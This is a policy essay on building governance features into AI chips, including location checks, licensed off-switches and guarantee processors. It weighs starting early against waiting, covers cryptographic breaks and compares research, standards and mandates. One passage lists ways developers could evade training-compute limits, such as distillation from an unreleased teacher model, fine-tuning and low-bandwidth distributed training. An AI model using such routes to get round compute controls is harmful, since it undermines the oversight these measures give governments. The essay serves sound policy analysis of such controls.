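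The examples are weaker than the general point. Rising costs also put buyers off the F-35, and the H20 dispute broke out even though Nvidia denied the chip had a backdoor. China already has a strong reason to replace American chips, because the United States can stop selling them. The effect on customers in Asia, the Middle East and Europe matters more, because they have more choice about where to buy. Nvidia's new rule that cloud companies outside the United States must use its monitoring tool will be an early test of whether these customers leave.

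CNAS expects that governance features could help American companies keep foreign markets. Export controls on whole countries already push buyers away, and features that verify a chip's location or user would let the United States replace those controls with narrower ones. The effect of a mandate on sales may therefore depend on whether the government relaxes other restrictions in return.

### Features that stay switched off

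The third argument for starting early is that chipmakers can build the dormant feature CNAS suggested into chips before anyone knows exactly when it will be needed. Once enough chips have it, the remaining lead time drops from about six years to about 18 months, the time needed for a firmware rule.

Starting early is like buying insurance that has to be paid for continuously, because chips retire and every new generation has to include the feature. If the need arises in 2040, chipmakers that started shipping the feature in 2030 will have paid for it for ten years before it is used. Petrie and Aarne's rough guide to an acceptable burden is 1–2% of data centre costs in typical cases, 5% if regulations require the feature and perhaps 20% if top leaders strongly support it. Companies would probably resist paying even 1–2% for a feature that was not in use.

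An inactive feature can also be a security risk. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes government backdoors in encryption, argues that attackers could exploit a location check to find chips in sensitive military or government systems, or use a built-in off-switch to shut them down. American and allied data centres would use the same chips, so one flaw could affect every user. Older chips might keep the flaw for as long as they are in use, even if it were fixed in later chips.

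Both the center and CSIS cite the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. A year later, a researcher at AT&T revealed a major flaw in the access mechanism, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip. CSIS adds that foreign companies advertised their products as more private alternatives.

Clipper is a closer parallel to an off-switch than to a location check. It gave a government access to private conversations, whereas a location check reveals only roughly where a chip is. An off-switch is riskier, because anyone who stole the signing key could do enormous damage. Requiring signatures from several governments would reduce this risk, but a dormant off-switch would still need as much testing as an active one. A government that wants to act early could start with features that do little harm if someone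 breaks them.

### Rules that nobody can predict yet

The first argument for waiting is that chip designers have to commit to their decisions for years. If they started in January 2027, they would have to settle most of the circuits by the end of 2028, and some of the chips would still be in use in 2036. US policy changes much faster than that. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that President Trump scrapped the Biden administration's rule on worldwide AI chip exports in May 2025. Trump later relaxed controls on some advanced chips and put a 25% tariff on them, while Congress was trying to tighten the rules.

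The London think tank also doubts that chips will always be a chokepoint, because developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and more efficient ways of running them. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built strong models cheaply. But CSIS says that DeepSeek used smuggled and sanctioned hardware along with chips it bought before the ban, so its success may reflect badly enforced controls as much as a declining need for chips.

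Inference, the work of running a finished model, is a more serious problem for early designs. Developers can make a model more capable without extra training by letting it work longer on each question. Ansari found almost no research on how to govern inference with hardware, so designers who started now would have little to work from. Ansari also describes other ways around a limit on training. A developer could train a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold. A developer could also adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, which typically takes less than 1% of the original computation.

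Some features would remain more useful than others after this shift. A location check or a licence for a chip's total work functions the same way whether the chip is training a model or running one. A counter that reports only large training runs could miss most of what matters. A cap on fast connections between chips may lose the most usefulness. Ansari cites research showing that large-scale training can work with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips, and the INTELLECT-1 training run, whose sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes.

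Training a model of a given ability takes less computation each year, which is a further reason to doubt that a feature built now would suit a distant need date. If the computation needed keeps falling by about two-thirds each year, a model that takes as many operations to train today as Grok 4 would take about 7×10^23 in six years. At the speed and 30% use assumed earlier, 36 H100s could train it in a year. After ten years, a single H100 could train it in about five months.

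Nobody knows whether that trend will continue for ten years, and one chip might not have enough memory for the job. Still, a long wait gives people more time to build models as capable as today's best on hardware that no data-centre mandate covers. The longer the wait, the more the case for building features into data-centre chips depends on Aarne and Petrie's judgement that governing the most powerful models at any given time would probably be enough.

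Flexible hardware would make it easier to correct a wrong guess about which rules will be needed. Petrie and Aarne's guarantee processor can run general-purpose code, so a government could replace a rule about training with a rule about inference through an update. But an update can't add a connection that the designers left out, so a processor without access to the chip's memory or network traffic can't enforce rules that depend on them. Designers who want to allow for different rules later should therefore worry more about what the feature can observe than about the first rule it will enforce.

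### When the cryptography in a chip fails

A feature can also become useless because someone breaks its cryptography. According to Ansari, Petrie's off-switch would check licences with elliptic-curve signatures and keep the public keys in a type of memory whose contents the factory fixes permanently. In this kind of signature, the private key is a secret number *d*, and the public key is a point *Q* on a curve:

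*Q* = *d* × *G*

*G* is a publicly known starting point, and multiplying it by *d* means adding *G* to itself *d* times under the curve's own rules. Calculating *Q* from *d* is easy, but working back from *Q* to *d* should be practically impossible. Anyone who found a practical way to do it could calculate the regulator's private key and write licences that an off-switch with a permanently fixed key would accept.

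On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of their unreleased models had led each company independently to flaws in some of the cryptographic methods used online. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they have always been there. The companies did not name the algorithms. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies still brought forward their own move to those standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

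Three days earlier, the NSA had urged the operators of sensitive US systems to hurry with the same change. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded from the NSA's wording that the widely used 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) was less sure, because the NSA had already been recommending larger keys before any new attack.

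If Valsorda is right, a chip with one of those curves built in could be out of date before it went on sale. Designers who began such a chip in January 2024 would be about to ship it in January 2027, and it might stay in service until 2033. Anthropic and OpenAI can change the cryptography in their software within months, but nobody can change an algorithm that is fixed in a chip's wiring. In this case, waiting three years to start the design would have avoided an expensive mistake.

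Moving to the newer standards doesn't remove the problem. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that separate work by Anthropic had slightly weakened the mathematics behind two of them. The company knew of no practical attack but was somewhat less confident in their long-term security. Valsorda considers the result completely theoretical and still recommends both standards. But as AI gets better at mathematics, fixing any algorithm in silicon for a decade is risky.

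The natural reply is to make the cryptography replaceable. In an account of the NSA advice, Otto stresses that being able to replace an algorithm matters as much as its strength. Hurst suggests that equipment buyers ask the vendor to show how to change the method a device uses to check its firmware, so that they know before signing the contract whether the change means replacing the circuit board. Petrie and Aarne want their guarantee processor to accept authorised updates and, ideally, to use quantum-resistant signatures from the start.

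A chip must use its existing cryptography to check that an update is genuine, so an attacker who breaks that cryptography before the update is installed can send updates the chip will accept. Designers could make this harder by requiring two signatures based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both. The update must also delete the old key because, as Hurst points out about internet certificates, adding a new trusted key doesn't protect a device that still trusts the old one.

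Replaceable cryptography would be harder to fit into Petrie's off-switch, which needs thousands of tiny security blocks. Ansari already considers 40,000 transistors per block a tight limit once designers add defences against physical attack. Post-quantum signatures are dozens of times longer than elliptic-curve ones, so each block would probably have to grow. A single guarantee processor has more room for replaceable cryptography. The December 2026 findings are therefore a strong reason not to start now on a design with fixed keys, but a much weaker reason not to start on one whose cryptography can be replaced.

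### If the wait is short

People who expect dangerous AI within a few years often conclude that integrated features will come too late and that effort should go into retrofits. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* estimates that retrofitted tamper-evident hardware could be widespread by about 2029–2033, three or four years before fully tamper-proof features. It concludes that governments may need less complete protection first, because highly dangerous AI could arrive before the tamper-proof features do.

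The model supports this. The table shows the chance that a one-year head start matters for a two-year firmware rule, a six-year integrated feature and a slow 12-year programme.

| Median wait (years) | Firmware rule (2 years) | Integrated feature (6 years) | Slow programme (12 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 14.5% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 3.5 | 12.2% | 5.5% | 1.6% |
| 4.6 | 10.3% | 5.7% | 2.3% |
| 14 | 4.4% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
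| 35 | 1.9% | 1.8% | 1.6% |

If the median wait is 1.4 years, hurrying firmware is about seven times as likely to matter as hurrying an integrated feature. The difference almost disappears if the median is 35 years, and the integrated feature's stronger security then matters more than speed.

Integrated features would still have value if the wait were short. Retrofits can't reliably stop a state that has abandoned a treaty, so a government that wanted to stop one would still want something stronger, even if it came late. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* adds that fast AI progress could speed up hardware development and frighten governments into acting, although it could also cause disasters and international tension that made cooperation harder. Some of the work is useful either way, because a guarantee processor that engineers first build as an attachment could later become part of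 the chip.

### Research, standards and mandates

"Starting early" can mean paying for research, agreeing on a standard or passing a mandate. The time left before dangerous AI arrives affects the case for each differently, because they differ in cost and in how easily a government can reverse them.

| Step | Main cost | How easily a government can reverse it | Effect of a longer wait |
|---|---|---|---|
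| Research | $10 million to $100 million for flexHEG | Easily, by ending the funding | Still worthwhile, because it shortens later work |
| Standards | Expert time and public testing | Fairly easily until chipmakers build to them | More time for open review |
| Mandates | A share of the cost of every data centre | With difficulty, because chips already sold keep the feature | Weaker case for haste, unless production is about to spread |

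Suppose having a feature in time would prevent $1 trillion of damage and the feature has an even chance of working. In the six-year model, a one-year head start is worth about $28 billion if the median wait is 4.6 years and about $9 billion if it is 35 years. The whole flexHEG research budget is tiny by comparison. Research that cut the lead time by a year would be worth about as much as starting the full programme a year earlier, and it wouldn't commit anyone to a rule. The research would be wasted only if nobody ever used the results.

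A mandate costs far more. If it added 1% to AI capital spending of $1 trillion a year, each extra year of compliance would cost $10 billion. That cost is well below the value of a head start if the median wait is 4.6 years, but slightly above it if the median wait is 35 years. These inputs are rough, and greater possible damage or a cheaper feature would justify an earlier mandate. A location check for export controls is easily worth its cost, because the need already exists and CSIS estimates that the trusted servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

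The sources agree most on standards. CSIS opposes a hasty mandate but wants the US standards agency, NIST, to review which features are feasible. CNAS supports features on chips and wants NIST to lead a government working group on them. Ansari warns that a law requiring immature technology would be unenforceable and would damage regulators' credibility, but recommends starting now on common rules for chip registers and hardware security.

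A long wait could make the standards better. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to adopt a quick interim standard based on existing technology, then work on a permanent one. They doubt that commercial designs will be secure enough for a treaty, because chipmakers rush products to market and seldom plan for an attacker as capable as a state. A slower, open process would let rival governments question every design choice. If they still didn't trust each other, each side could supply its own guarantee processor, and the machine would lock if the two disagreed. This would take more time and might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10%.

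CNAS suggests a step between a standard and a mandate. The US government could promise chipmakers that build in specified security features better access to foreign markets, for example by agreeing not to extend export controls to new countries. This would encourage companies to begin design work without a law, at little public cost. The promise would be easier to withdraw than a mandate, but companies might hesitate to invest if they expected the next administration to break it.

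How long a government can spend on research and standards before it passes a mandate depends on whether that work shortens the remaining lead time. With a median wait of 14 years, delaying a six-year programme by three years would lower the chance of being ready in time from 74% to 64%. If those three years of preparation cut the remaining lead time from six years to four, the feature would arrive only one year later than if the programme had begun at once, and the chance would fall only to 70%.
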